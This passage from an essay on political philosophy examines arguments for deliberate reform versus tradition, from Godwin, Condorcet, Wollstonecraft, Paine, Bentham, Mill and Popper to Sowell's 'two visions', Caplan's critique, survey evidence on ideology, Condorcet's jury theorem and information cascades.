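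Criticising one of a society's rules by appeal to its others works best where people already accept some principle of equal treatment. Campaigners for wives' property rights could appeal to rights that other adults had. Where some people are considered born to serve under law, religion and custom alike, a critic who may use only the society's own rules has much less to appeal to. Burke could still appeal to a higher law, as he did against Hastings, but Hayek thought no universally valid system of ethics could ever be known.

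## The case for explicit reason and deliberate design

Godwin thought people could discover a universally valid system of ethics by arguing, though Hayek doubted that anyone could know one. In *An Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793), Godwin reasoned that human beings are alike in most of the ways that matter, so there must be "one best mode of social existence" and a single code of duties. Few later defenders of deliberate reform shared this confidence, and their best arguments don't depend on it.

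### Beliefs that have lost their reasons

Burke praised prejudice because it lets people act well without stopping to reason. In the revised text of his book, Godwin used the same word for a belief whose holder has forgotten the evidence for it. He thought no habit was more destructive than treating a judgement "as final, and not open to review".

Suppose the villagers first kept their cattle off the common until May because the lower part flooded every spring. If somebody later drains that land, villagers who remember the floods will see that they can change the date. Those who know only the date will keep it, and their cattle will go short of grass for several weeks a year. Burke could reply that the rule served the village well for centuries, and he might be right. But people who pass on a rule without its reason make it harder for their successors to notice when the rule is out of date.

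Godwin opposed state schools on this ground, which may surprise readers who think of him as a planner. He thought a public institution tends to keep teaching whatever people believed when they founded it, and he repeated the common complaint that universities were a century behind the best-informed people outside them. He also expected governments to use schools to strengthen themselves.

Godwin's argument that discussion lets truth win has three steps. People do what they think best, so anyone who clearly grasps a truth will act on it. The evidence for a truth grows as people study it. Errors last mainly because governments and churches reward people for professing them, as the Church of England did by requiring its clergy to subscribe to thirty-nine articles of belief. If the rewards and punishments stopped, Godwin thought, truth would keep gaining converts. Even badly mistaken people could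 help, because two people rarely have exactly the same prejudices, so each can correct some of the other's.

Godwin compared truth to trade, which economists of his day thought did best without government protection. He also used a version of the knowledge problem against monarchy. As Thomas (2019) explains, he asked how even the wisest and kindest king could understand the wants of millions. Godwin wanted small districts to run their own affairs, and he advised against any political change until the public called for it. So he and Hayek agreed about the ignorance of rulers but disagreed about whether people need to understand the arrangements they live under.

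In 1793 Godwin predicted that hardly any great falsehood would survive three years if everybody told all the truth they knew. He asked who had ever seen error defeat truth without help from power, but false claims for quack medicines have often done so. The weakest step in his argument is the one from grasping a truth to acting on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* (2000), by 1800 he had accepted that feeling, not judgement, is the source of human actions, and he credited David Hume with changing his mind.

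The encyclopedia's article adds that Godwin's defence of private judgement can survive this retreat. Even if people in general reason badly, somebody else wouldn't necessarily reason better on their behalf. This is a good reply to rulers and censors, but a weaker one to Burke and Hayek, who would leave many questions to custom or the market rather than to a superior judge.

### Condorcet's schools and sums

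Condorcet wrote his best-known statement of hope while hiding from the revolutionary government that had ordered his arrest. He died in 1794, and the book appeared the next year. In its final chapter, *10th Epoch. Future Progress of Man*, he says that people can improve without limit, but he doesn't promise that they will become perfect. For this reason, Baker (2004) translates the idea as "betterment" in *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind*.

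Condorcet wanted schooling for everyone because he didn't want the educated to rule the rest. He thought even people who could study for only a few years should learn to manage their affairs, know their rights, judge other people's conduct, and choose and watch the people who govern for them. He accepted that some people would always know much more than others, but he wanted nobody to have to give the knowledgeable "blind and unlimited confidence". Daston (2007) finds that enlightenment, as Condorcet understood it, required certain habits of thought and feeling as well as facts.

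Condorcet also wanted to apply mathematics to politics. A glance may be enough to show that a policy does far more good than harm, but when the two are nearly equal, somebody has to calculate which is greater. His best example is insurance. Most families lived on one person's work, and that person's death or old age could ruin them. If 100 workers each pay £10 into a fund and 50 of them live to 65, each survivor gets £20 plus interest. He proposed similar funds for widows, orphans and young people who needed money to start work.

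Insurance gets useful knowledge by lumping people together, although Hayek complained that statisticians lump together things that differ in ways that matter locally. Neither a worker nor his neighbours know when he will die, but anyone with enough burial records can estimate how many in a hundred will reach 65. Some knowledge therefore becomes available only when someone gathers the fragments in one place. This argument supports calculation but not necessarily government, because, as Condorcet pointed out, private associations could run the funds too.

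Condorcet was much too sure that Europeans had little to learn. He condemned their massacres and monopolies in Africa and Asia, but he expected the peoples there to adopt "simple truths and infallible methods" from European books. He thought some tribes might disappear, but didn't consider what knowledge would be lost with them. He was less complacent about Europe's own customs. He argued that no difference of body or mind justified giving women fewer rights, and that the inequality had begun as an abuse of strength.

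### Whose settlement was it?

Mary Wollstonecraft, the English writer who later married Godwin, answered Burke's *Reflections* within weeks in *A Vindication of the Rights of Men* (1790). She accused him of treating customs hardened by "ignorance and mistaken self-interest" as the fruit of experience, and she wanted to know whose experience he meant. Kings and barons had settled much of England's constitution in an age when, she said, a man might pay a small fine for killing another man but die for killing a deer. The fact that a settlement lasts under those conditions shows that it suited the people who had power. It is little evidence of how well the settlement suited women, or labourers, whom the navy could still seize and force to serve.

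Wollstonecraft argued that if age and a prudent regard for self-interest counted for as much as Burke claimed, nobody should ever abolish the slave trade. The trade had lasted for centuries and made its investors rich, so a defender could have found many passages in the *Reflections* to support it. Burke did want to end the trade, but on grounds of justice and humanity.

Two years later, in *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* (1792), Wollstonecraft gave a more generous account of tradition. She denied that our ancestors were fools and argued that people probably had some reason for most opinions when they first adopted them. Often, though, the reason was a local expedient, and later generations kept the opinion because it was old, even when the reason no longer applied or nobody could trace it.

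Thomas Paine replied to Burke in *Rights of Man* (1791–92), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Paine* calls the most widely read pamphlet of the British reform movement in the 1790s. Burke had quoted the Parliament that put William and Mary on the throne, which submitted itself and its posterity to them for ever. Paine answered that no Parliament has the right to bind people who aren't yet born. Old laws remain in force, he said, only because the living consent to them by not repealing them. In his *Dissertation on the First Principles of Government* (1795), Paine also rejected prescription, arguing that a hereditary government that had no right to begin has no right to continue.

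In a letter of 1789, Thomas Jefferson calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about nineteen years, and suggested that every law and constitution should lapse after that time. James Madison replied that the living often benefit from what the dead built or borrowed money for, and that people would fight over property whenever the laws were about to expire.

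Paine argues that the dead have no authority over the living, but much of Burke's argument is about evidence. A person can agree with Paine that the dead have no right to command her and still think they learned something worth knowing.

### Bentham and Mill on experience

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, attacked the claim about evidence directly. Singer (2015) says Bentham began *The Book of Fallacies* in 1809 to expose the arguments politicians used to block reforms, such as abolishing "rotten boroughs", where a landowner could in effect pick the member of Parliament. By 1811 he had sorted nearly fifty of these arguments, including the appeal to "the wisdom of our ancestors".

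Bentham agreed that experience makes people wiser and that the older of two living people usually has more of it. But earlier generations had less experience to draw on than later ones. People who lived in 1500 seem old to us, but they had three centuries less of it than Bentham's readers did. He thought their mistakes were more instructive than their opinions, because later generations can see what those mistakes led to.

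Burke could answer that a tradition contains the experience of many generations. But if experience is what counts, the living are in the best position to judge a traditional rule, provided they use what earlier people learned. They are the latest of those generations, and they know how the rule has worked since its makers died.

That proviso is the main difficulty with Bentham's argument, since people forget. A village may build on low ground because its last great flood was 150 years ago. Writing down the reason can help. After a tsunami in 1933, the people of Aneyoshi in Japan put up a stone telling their descendants to remember the disaster and not to build homes below that point. The 2011 tsunami did not reach the houses above the stone.

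In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), John Stuart Mill argued against laws that placed wives under their husbands' control and kept women out of politics and the professions. Defenders of these laws said that experience supported them and that their critics had only theories. Mill replied that the existing system itself rested "upon theory only", because nobody had ever tried another.

Mill accepted that the wide adoption of rule by men would have been some evidence that it was best at the time, if societies had chosen it after trying rule by women, equality and various mixtures and comparing the results. Even then, circumstances might have changed since. But he argued that no society had made such a comparison. Men were physically stronger and had kept women in subjection from the earliest times, and lawmakers then turned this fact into a legal right.

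A custom's survival is better evidence that it is good if people were free to abandon it. Suppose a custom is equally likely to be good or bad, and that where people are free to change, 90 per cent of good customs last a century but only 30 per cent of bad ones do. A surviving custom then has a 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75 per cent, chance of being good. Where the law forbids every alternative, bad customs may last as often as good ones, in which case a surviving custom has only a 50 per cent chance of being good, however old it is.

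Mill added that the law, which prevented any trial of an alternative, also distorted the evidence about the existing arrangement. Men who claimed to know women's nature had observed women only under a system that trained them to please men. A husband might not know even his own wife's opinions, because she was in his power and had reason to hide some of them.

Mill's remedy would have suited Hayek. Mill said there was no need to forbid women to do what they couldn't do, and that competition would keep them out of work that men did better. He asked only for an end to the protection that men enjoyed. Lifting the bans on women would also provide the missing experience of what they could do.

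Bentham and Mill made the strongest epistemic objections to deference, because even someone with a low opinion of human reason can't easily dismiss them. Godwin asked his readers to trust discussion, and Paine asked them to accept a principle about rights. Bentham and Mill instead started from Burke's premise that experience is a better guide than theory. Bentham asked who has the most experience, and Mill asked whether that experience included any comparison.

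Mill's argument still doesn't show that an untried alternative is better. He dealt with this by placing the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict liberty, which is a moral principle, not a finding from experience. His argument also counts against reformers who want to replace everything at once, since their system is untried too. The comparison has since become possible in the case of women. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, and most other countries followed without the collapse of family life that opponents had predicted.

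### Reformers who expect to be wrong

Godwin expected a single right answer and Condorcet expected infallible methods. Three twentieth-century philosophers gave up both hopes and still wanted people to change their institutions deliberately.

John Dewey proposed in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) that governments treat policies as working hypotheses. For example, a city that lowered its speed limit would predict the effect on accidents, count them, and revise the limit if the prediction failed. Dewey didn't want to leave this to officials because, he said, the person who wears a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. Officials who don't ask the people a policy affects therefore lack part of the evidence. He later contrasted a planned society, which follows a blueprint imposed from above, with one that is continuously planning.

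Otto Neurath, an Austrian economist and philosopher, ran a central planning office in Bavaria for several weeks during the revolution of 1919, yet he was also a critic of overconfident reason. In a 1913 essay, he used the term "pseudorationalism" for the insistence that reason must always pick out one best course. The evidence often leaves several courses equally sensible, and he thought it more honest to draw lots between them than to invent a reason for choosing one. He compared people revising their knowledge to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea because they can never take it into dry dock and start again.

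Neurath kept to this in his plans for the economy. He argued that no single unit, including money, could settle questions such as how much coal to burn now and how much to leave for later generations. He wanted planners to draw up several complete plans and describe the housing, food, working hours and health each would bring, so that the public could choose. In Vienna he founded a museum that presented social statistics in pictures for people with little schooling, as Condorcet might have wished.

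Mill's objection applies to this proposal. Voters would compare descriptions of the plans, but the country would then live under only one of them. If it went badly, nobody would know whether another would have done better. To write the descriptions, planners would have to foresee how millions of people would respond, which Hayek thought they couldn't know.

Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher and a friend of Hayek's, accepted much of Hayek's case. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, first published as articles in 1944 and 1945, he said that a planner can centralise power but not the knowledge spread over many minds. He also thought that most institutions had grown without a designer. He concluded that reformers should work as *piecemeal engineers*. They should pick a definite evil, such as unemployment, predict how a particular change will affect it, then compare the prediction with the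 result and look out for side effects.

Popper warned against reforms so complicated that nobody can separate causes from effects. Suppose a country changes its land law, currency, schools, courts and tariffs in the same year, and the economy shrinks. Each reform may have helped or hurt, which gives 32 possible combinations, and the government has only one result to judge them by. If it changes only the tariffs, it has two possibilities to consider, though other events may also have affected the economy.

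Burke had also recommended slow steps, but Popper asked for a prediction specific enough to be proved wrong. A reformer's claim that a change will improve the nation's character is too vague to meet that standard, and so is a conservative's claim that an old custom holds society together.

### Choosing experts, missing reasons and large mistakes

All of these programmes rely on people who know more than others, and somebody has to choose those people. Godwin wrote that if reformers convinced enough educated people and gave the public "guides and instructors", reform would succeed, though only gradually. Condorcet relied on well-schooled citizens to supervise those in power. But citizens who need an engineer usually can't check all of the engineer's calculations.

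Mill's solution was worse. In 1859 he suggested that if an unskilled labourer had one vote, a lawyer, doctor or clergyman should have five or six. He also wanted to let anyone earn the extra votes by examination. Still, he took a man's occupation as a sign of his judgement when most poor men had never had a chance to enter a profession. In *The Subjection of Women* he saw that people can't infer a woman's abilities from a position the law has forced on her.

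Dewey and Popper have better replies. Dewey thought that experts cut off from the public become a class with its own interests and lose touch with the needs they are supposed to serve. He wanted experts to establish the facts and the public to decide what to do about them. Popper proposed asking how people can get rid of bad rulers before they do too much damage, instead of asking who should rule. This demands less of voters, since they can see that a bridge has fallen down without understanding engineering. It works less well when the damage is slow or falls on people without a vote.

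Reasons that nobody can yet state are a harder problem. By Godwin's standard, we would have to dismiss the villager who is right about the cattle but can't explain why. Dewey and Popper don't have to, because they can test a practice by its results. A baker who can't describe the feel of good dough can still enter his loaves in a blind tasting, and a tenant can report that she feels less safe on a redesigned estate without knowing which change is responsible.

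Testing by results fails when people can't say what they would lose, or when nobody measures it. A planning inquiry can count the damp rooms in an old street more easily than the neighbours who look after one another's children. The demand for stated reasons also favours people with schooling and confidence, so it can silence the people Wollstonecraft and Mill were speaking for. Wollstonecraft and Mill would reply that those people should be educated and listened to. That is a good answer in the long run, but it doesn't help a tenant whose hearing is next week.

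Mistakes in large schemes are hard to find partly because the people in charge don't want to hear about them. Popper argued that a government set on rebuilding a whole society has to ignore many complaints to finish the job, and so it also suppresses the reasonable ones. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials reported enormous harvests that didn't exist. The state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people died in the famine.

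Defenders of deliberate reform reply that a large program can be designed to show whether it works. When Mexico began paying poor rural mothers in 1997 to keep their children in school, it randomly chose which of 506 villages would receive the money first. Researchers compared villages with and without the payments and found that more children stayed in school where mothers received them.

Some changes can't be tried on a small scale first. Sweden had to switch from driving on the left to driving on the right all at once, which it did one morning in September 1967. Trials are also unnecessary when the objection to a practice doesn't depend on uncertain effects. Wollstonecraft didn't need an experiment to know that the slave trade should end, though she could have learned something from one about the best way to end it.

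## Whether thinkers and voters divide into two visions

Popper and Mill don't fit easily into either of Sowell's two visions. Popper thought planners couldn't gather dispersed knowledge, yet he wanted governments to reform institutions deliberately. Mill attacked custom with explicit arguments but then left the outcome to competition. Sowell expected such cases, and in chapter 5 he sets out a test for deciding whether a thinker belongs to a vision.

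### Sowell's test and the hybrids

The test consists of two questions about any social philosophy. The *locus of discretion* is who makes social decisions, and the *mode of discretion* is the kind of reasoning or process they use. Suppose a town has to decide how much bread to bake. In the constrained vision, each baker decides for his own business, and the town's total emerges from the bakers' dealings with customers without anyone choosing it. In the unconstrained vision, people acting on the town's behalf, whom Sowell calls surrogates, set the total for the common good and give their reasons.

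Sowell thinks looser contrasts can't define the visions. A concern with trade-offs, for example, doesn't by itself make someone a constrained thinker, because a planning commission makes trade-offs too. The American philosopher John Rawls built *A Theory of Justice* (1971) around a trade-off between equality and production. Sowell still classes him as unconstrained, because in Rawls's theory "society" chooses the trade-off, using principles that Rawls derives by explicit reasoning.

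Some philosophies give mixed answers, and Sowell calls these hybrids. Marx held that each era's technology limits what people can do, and he considered slavery justified under the narrow limits of ancient times. In his account of capitalism, competition forces owners to cut prices. His collaborator Friedrich Engels wrote that everyone's conflicting wills produce "something that no one willed", and Adam Smith could have agreed. But Marx expected technology to remove the limits eventually, and he wanted people to replace capitalism by collective and deliberate choice.

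Utilitarianism, which judges actions and institutions by how much happiness they produce, mixes the visions differently. Bentham thought people were incurably selfish, but that lawmakers could design rewards and punishments to make that selfishness serve the public. In economics he left decisions to individuals, and he criticized Smith for accepting legal limits on interest rates. Mill wrote that a society can distribute its wealth however it likes but can't choose the consequences.

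Fascism is harder for Sowell to classify. He says it isn't an unconstrained vision, because it justifies the leader's power by nation, race and force instead of stated reasons. Later in the same chapter he calls it "an unconstrained vision of governance" that borrowed symbols from the constrained vision, such as loyalty and obedience.

### Four combinations, two visions

The American economist Bryan Caplan argues in a critical essay, *Thomas Sowell's A Conflict of Visions*, that the test misplaces several thinkers Sowell relies on. Godwin wanted individuals to decide for themselves, but through explicit reasoning. Thomas Hobbes, the English philosopher who published *Leviathan* in 1651, also reasoned explicitly and concluded that everyone should obey a single sovereign. European conservatives distrusted explicit reasoning, but many wanted a powerful central state to uphold tradition.

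Sowell's two questions allow four combinations:

| | By explicit reason | By tradition and evolved practice |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals decide | Godwin | Smith, Hayek |
| A central authority decides | Hobbes, Rawls | Many European conservatives |

The constrained vision is at the top right and the unconstrained vision at the bottom left. Godwin, Sowell's purest example of the unconstrained vision, is in neither corner. Hobbes is in the unconstrained corner, although Caplan says Sowell treats him as constrained because Hobbes had such a low opinion of human nature.

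Caplan supplies a reply for Sowell. Sowell claims that most leading thinkers in fact fall into one vision or the other, not that logic permits only two, so a few who fit neither wouldn't refute him. He says in chapter 5 that the two visions don't cover every philosophy.

The reply doesn't help with Godwin, who is Sowell's main example and so can't be treated as a rare exception. Sowell also argues that Godwin's individuals are surrogates in a sense, since each chooses with everybody's benefit in mind. But that describes their motives, and each still decides for himself, just as a baker who worked for everybody's benefit would still run his own bakery. Caplan adds that Paine and Condorcet broadly supported free markets too, so the three are united much more by their faith in reason than by their views on who should decide.

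Hobbes is a less serious problem for Sowell's division, because Sowell could reclassify him and has a good reason to. In chapter 5 he argues that a low opinion of human nature is necessary but not sufficient for a constrained vision, and that the same limits must apply to everyone, including "the noblest leader". Hobbes gave his sovereign almost unlimited power, so he didn't apply the limits to rulers as *The Federalist Papers* did. But if Sowell reclassified Hobbes, he would have to accept that pessimism about people can lead to central power as easily as to markets.

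European conservatives are the hardest case for the reply because there were so many of them. Caplan says that they opposed the free market from the start, and that even Britain's Conservative Party didn't commit to free-market ideas until Margaret Thatcher led it. Sowell can't claim that his scheme covers most political thought when it leaves out a movement that large. Caplan suspects that Sowell generalised from the postwar United States, where people who favoured markets did tend to be more pessimistic about human reason.

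Sowell can exclude fascism without contradicting himself, since he allows for visions outside his scheme. Caplan objects that fascism shows the scheme has the wrong endpoints. Some people think reason is powerful, some think it is weak, and others think it is useless or harmful. That makes the constrained vision a middle position, and Sowell's continuum has no place for the third group.

Nobody seems to have measured what share of thinkers fit Sowell's scheme. Sowell chose his examples and Caplan chose his counterexamples, so neither list can show it. A fairer test would have several readers independently classify every author in a standard anthology of political thought. If the readers often disagreed, or put a third of the authors in neither vision, the claim that thinkers divide into two visions would be hard to defend.

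### A tradition of central planning

Another of Caplan's objections is logical, so counting how many thinkers fit the two visions can't answer it. Suppose a constrained thinker lives in a country that has had central planning for generations. She can't defend its traditions without supporting decisions by a central authority, or let individuals decide without overturning established institutions. Caplan sees a similar but milder problem for an unconstrained thinker who finds good arguments that decentralised decisions work better, because she must give up either those arguments or her preferred decision-makers.

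A reader commenting on the 2009 Econlib post about Caplan's essay dismissed the planned society as hypothetical and said that Sowell was writing about visions people have actually held. But Sowell himself mentions a real case, the Soviet Union. By the 1980s it had practiced central planning for more than half a century, and people sometimes called the communists who opposed reform "conservative".

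A better answer uses Mill's point about customs that people aren't free to abandon. The Soviet state had punished private trade, so the survival of planning was poor evidence that it worked. This answer is consistent, but it makes free choice the basic principle and tradition only a source of evidence. It also requires someone to use explicit reasoning to judge which institutions grew freely and which depended on force.

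The constrained vision leaves open how fast to dismantle a planned economy. In January 1992 Russia's government freed most prices at once, and large-scale privatisation followed. That year the economist Peter Murrell used conservative arguments like Burke's to support slower reform. People who believed in markets and in the limits of reason could therefore disagree about the pace of reform.

Caplan also doubts that the visions lead to the policies Sowell derives from them. Sowell says constrained thinkers want strong armed forces to deter attack. Caplan replies that people who distrust powerful experts should also distrust generals and prefer a modest foreign policy. Sowell could answer that deterrence is an incentive, and constrained thinkers recommend using incentives to deal with selfish people. Both derivations are reasonable, so the vision alone doesn't determine the policy.

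Caplan would sort thinkers by policy instead, with free markets at one end and government control at the other. He thinks optimism about human reason best supports markets. The economist Arnold Kling defends Sowell in the Econlib post by asking what people do when a market produces a result they dislike. He argues that those who favour markets only because wise people have judged them best will intervene when the wise change their minds, while those who doubt that anyone is wise enough will not. This is a good reason to study people's assumptions as well as their policies, but it doesn't show that the assumptions come in only two sets.

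### Hayek against the conservatives

Sowell puts Burke and Hayek in the same camp, yet Hayek ended *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) with an essay called "Why I Am Not a Conservative". He admired some conservative thinkers, including Joseph de Maistre, a fierce opponent of the French Revolution, for understanding that language, law and morals grow without a designer. But he complained that conservatives usually admired such growth only in the past, that they wanted to use government to stop or slow unplanned changes, and that they didn't mind coercion much if they approved of its purpose.

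Hayek and de Maistre both distrusted explicit reasoning as a way of designing a society, but by the test in chapter 5 they disagreed about the locus of discretion. De Maistre concluded that people should submit to the monarchy and the church, while Hayek wanted to let them try new things, even though nobody could predict the results.

Hayek also answered Caplan's question about planned societies decades earlier. He wrote that most of the world urgently needed "a thorough sweeping away of the obstacles to free growth". Where government had smothered spontaneous change, he wanted a great deal of reform, however old the controls were. He thought people in the United States could still defend liberty by defending old institutions, but only because those institutions were liberal.

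Hayek aligned himself with Burke by calling himself an Old Whig, Burke's name for those who kept to the principles of 1688. So Sowell has grounds for putting the two together, but "Why I Am Not a Conservative" counts against treating respect for tradition and trust in individual choice as parts of one outlook. Hayek even rejected the usual left-right line in favor of a triangle, with socialists, conservatives and liberals like himself at the corners.

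The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen claimed the constrained vision for a very different programme in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), which calls for rapid technological change. He says the vision means taking people as they are, testing ideas and letting individuals choose, and he cites Hayek's knowledge problem as an argument against central direction. That fits the constrained vision on Sowell's criterion of the locus of discretion, meaning who makes the decisions. But Andreessen also says that more technology can solve any material problem, and Sowell considered hoping for solutions typical of the unconstrained vision. Hayek might have welcomed the pace of change Andreessen wants, but Burke would probably have opposed it.

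### A survey in Oklahoma

Sowell thought ordinary people have visions too. For *Political Perspectives in Central Oklahoma*, Davenport (2000) sent questionnaires to 320 elected officials and business and community leaders around Oklahoma City to find out whether their visions match their politics, and 125 were returned. Twelve questions on Sowell's scheme each had one constrained and one unconstrained answer, and Davenport classified people by which kind they chose more often.

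| Self-description | Constrained | Unconstrained | Evenly split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 88% | 7% | 5% |
| Moderate | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Liberal | 24% | 76% | 0% |

The scheme separated liberals from conservatives well. When asked what causes crime, 98 per cent of conservatives chose flaws in human nature, while about three-quarters of liberals chose social inequalities. The two groups also disagreed sharply over whether law should be stable or flexible.

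Moderates, the largest group, were less consistent in their answers. Two-thirds blamed crime on human nature, but 65 per cent also said that people fail because of social conditions, slightly more than among liberals. Because there were so many moderates, a person Davenport classed as constrained was about as likely to be a moderate as a conservative.

The three groups answered several questions alike. Large majorities of each, including every liberal who answered, said that incentives are the best way to get people to act in the interests of others. The only other choice was to require such behaviour. Godwin's answer, that people can learn to care about others for their own sake, was not an option, so the result doesn't show that respondents preferred Smith's view to his. Nearly everybody also agreed that equality means having the same opportunity. Sowell could have predicted this, since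 he says in chapter 6 that people with either vision speak of equal opportunity but mean different things by it.

The answers on social problems such as poverty fit Sowell's theory less well. The question offered a choice between finding solutions and weighing trade-offs, which is one of his main contrasts, and most liberals (76 per cent), moderates (about 70 per cent) and conservatives (62 per cent) chose solutions. Perhaps the respondents took "solutions" in the everyday sense of doing something useful, in which case the question didn't measure the contrast. If they understood it in Sowell's sense, most of Oklahoma's conservatives disagreed with him.

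Some of the successful sorting may also be circular. One question asked whether a free market without government interference distributes goods fairly and effectively. Most Americans would guess a person's party from the answer, so the question tests political opinion at least as much as any deeper assumption. Many respondents complained that the forced choices didn't fit their views, and a sizeable share of the answers to some questions were blank. The sample was small and local, and only about 21 people in it called themselves liberal, so each one accounts for nearly five percentage points of the liberal results.

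Davenport also tested the linguist George Lakoff's rival theory on the same people. Lakoff argues that conservatives think of the nation as a family with a strict father, and liberals as one with nurturing parents. His scheme matched 86 per cent of liberals and 63 per cent of conservatives, so it did better than Sowell's with liberals and worse with conservatives. Sorting committed liberals from committed conservatives is not enough to show that a theory explains why they disagree.

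### Do opinions come in one package?

Sowell begins his book by asking why the same people keep opposing each other on unrelated issues. Political scientists have found that people's positions on different issues are less closely linked than this suggests. Feldman and Johnston (2014), in *Understanding the determinants of political ideology*, showed that describing Americans' views on domestic policy takes at least two scales, one economic and one social, and that very different factors predict where a person stands on each. According to In-Mind's *Political ideology is more than just "liberal" and "conservative"*, Feldman and Johnston found that people who strongly want firm answers tend to be conservative on social questions but liberal, in the American sense, on economic ones.

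If visions produced the packages, similar packages should appear in many countries. Malka, Lelkes and Soto (2017), in *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?*, tested this with surveys from 99 nations. They found that the familiar pairing of cultural conservatism with right-wing economic views was uncommon. More often, people who wanted to protect traditional morals also wanted the state to protect their living standards. Many voters therefore resemble the European conservatives in Caplan's essay, who combined tradition with a strong state.

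Newer work suggests the same. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026) places 2.13 million people in 155 countries on five scales: social liberalism, economics, commitment to democracy, hostility to elites and the role of religion in government. Even within East Asia, the scale on which people are most divided varies by country. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examines what people write to chatbots about politics and finds correlations of 0.21 to 0.36 between their economic and social positions. Even at 0.36, one position accounts for only about 13 per cent of the variation in the other.

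Voters may learn from party politicians which opinions go together. In *A political spectrograph*, Sabin-Miller, McGrath and Eisenberg (2026) asked 508 Americans to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative and to judge ten policy positions. A person's place on the scale accounted for 61 per cent of the variation in their average policy score, and people largely agreed on how liberal or conservative a statement was. But views on some issues, such as global trade, hardly varied along the scale. Sabin-Miller and colleagues suggest that most people use the scale to communicate their politics, not to derive their opinions.

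Delespaul (2025) compared eight European democracies and found similar economic and cultural dimensions in all of them, but where particular groups of voters stood on those dimensions depended on the country's politics and party system. This supports the idea that parties matter, since it's hard to see why the party system would make so much difference if voters' positions came mainly from a vision of human nature.

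Sowell's defenders can fairly object that none of these studies measured visions. Sowell says that visions don't coincide with left and right, and a question about abortion or taxes doesn't measure beliefs about how much a planner can know. Kling would go further and say that only elites have visions, while most people rely on folk beliefs that elites exploit. If so, surveys of the public wouldn't count against the theory, but Sowell would have to give up his claim that everyone has a vision.

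Barker and Marietta (2020), in *Premise Disputes and Political Ideology*, come closer to testing Sowell's idea. They used surveys and experiments to separate people's values from their *premises*, meaning general beliefs about what human nature and society are like. They found that premises are a distinct part of political thinking, about as important as several well-known values. This supports Sowell's view that beliefs about how the world works help to divide people, but not the stronger view that differences in values mostly follow from those beliefs.

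### Separate questions

The two visions also tie together factual beliefs that people can hold separately. Suppose a city is thinking of taking over its private bus companies and redesigning their routes. Someone trying to decide whether this would work needs to ask at least five things:

- Can the transport office find out where people want to travel, or do drivers and local managers know things that never reach it?
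- Given what the office knows, can its analysts predict how a new network would perform?
- Will the people in charge try to serve passengers, and could better training or incentives make them do so?
- Have the present routes lasted because they suit passengers, or because a licence kept competitors out?
- If the new network fails, who will notice, and can the city bring the old one back?

Answering one question doesn't settle the others. The office might learn more about journeys from ticket records than any driver knows, while councillors sent buses past the homes of their own supporters. Bentham would have worried about the councillors and trusted the analysts. Godwin would have had more hope for the councillors' characters but wanted each district to run its own buses. Two residents who agreed on all five answers could still disagree about whether a village with six passengers a day should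 keep its bus.

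## Whether long survival shows that many minds approved

A bus route that has run for sixty years can seem to have the approval of everyone who planned it, drove it or rode on it. Burke saw old laws and customs in much the same way. Sowell's example of person *x*, whom twenty-three earlier generations support against a cleverer contemporary, relies on the same idea. This is the *many-minds argument*, which holds that a judgement shared by many people or generations is more likely to be right than one person's. Because it is a claim about probability, anyone can work out when it is true.

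### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematics comes from Condorcet, who had much less respect for old customs than Burke did. In an essay of 1785 he considered a group voting on a question that has two possible answers, one of them right. His theorem needs three conditions:

- Everyone is answering the same question.
- Each person is more likely to be right than wrong.
- The votes are independent, so that one person's mistake doesn't make another person's mistake any likelier.

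If all three hold, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows.

Suppose villagers vote on whether early grazing harms the grass, and each has a 55 per cent chance of being right. The majority of three voters is right 57.5 per cent of the time, the majority of 101 about 84 per cent, and the majority of 1,001 more than 99.9 per cent. On average, 55 per cent of the votes are right in a group of any size, but luck matters less in a large group. The share of right votes typically differs from 55 per cent by about five percentage points among 101 voters, which is sometimes enough to make the majority wrong, but by only about one and a half points among 1,001.

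If each generation that kept a custom counts as voting for it, an old custom could be far more reliable than any of the people who followed it. But large numbers also magnify error when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If each has a 45 per cent chance of being right, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 16 per cent of the time, and the majority in a group of 1,001 almost never is. People can easily be wrong more often than right when they share a prejudice, or when someone else suffers for their mistake.

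Independence is the hardest condition for a tradition to meet. Villagers vote independently if each weighs the arguments for himself, even after discussing them with the others. The condition fails when they copy a neighbour's vote because he is their neighbour, or because they assume he must know.

### When people copy one another

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models what happens when sensible people learn from one another's choices. In the basic model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private hint, which is correct with probability *p*, and sees earlier people's choices but not their hints. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

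Suppose a new kind of bean really is better than the old one, and four farmers decide in turn whether to plant it.

1. Ann has nothing but her own hint, so she follows it.
2. Ben can work out Ann's hint from what she did. If his own hint agrees with hers, he does the same. If it disagrees, the two hints cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. Cora sees that Ann and Ben both planted the bean. Ann's hint must have been favourable and Ben's probably was, so an unfavourable hint of her own isn't enough to change her mind. She plants the bean whatever her hint is.
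4. Dan realises that Cora would have planted it anyway, so her choice gives him no new information. He is in the same position as she was and also plants it, and so does everybody after him.

This is an *information cascade*, a sequence in which people copy earlier choices and so add no information of their own. If Ann and Ben had both refused the bean, everyone after them would have refused it too. If one had accepted it and the other refused, their hints would have cancelled out, and Cora would have relied on her own, as Ann did.

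Ann and Ben both plant the bean if both have favourable hints, or if Ann's is favourable, Ben's isn't and his coin comes down for planting. The chance of this is p² + p(1 − p)/2, or p(p + 1)/2. When *p* is 0.55, they both plant it about 43 per cent of the time and both refuse it about 33 per cent. The rest of the time the process starts again. The chance that the farmers eventually settle on the right choice is therefore 0.426/(0.426 + 0.326), or in general

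p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)]

which is 56.6 per cent here, however many farmers follow.

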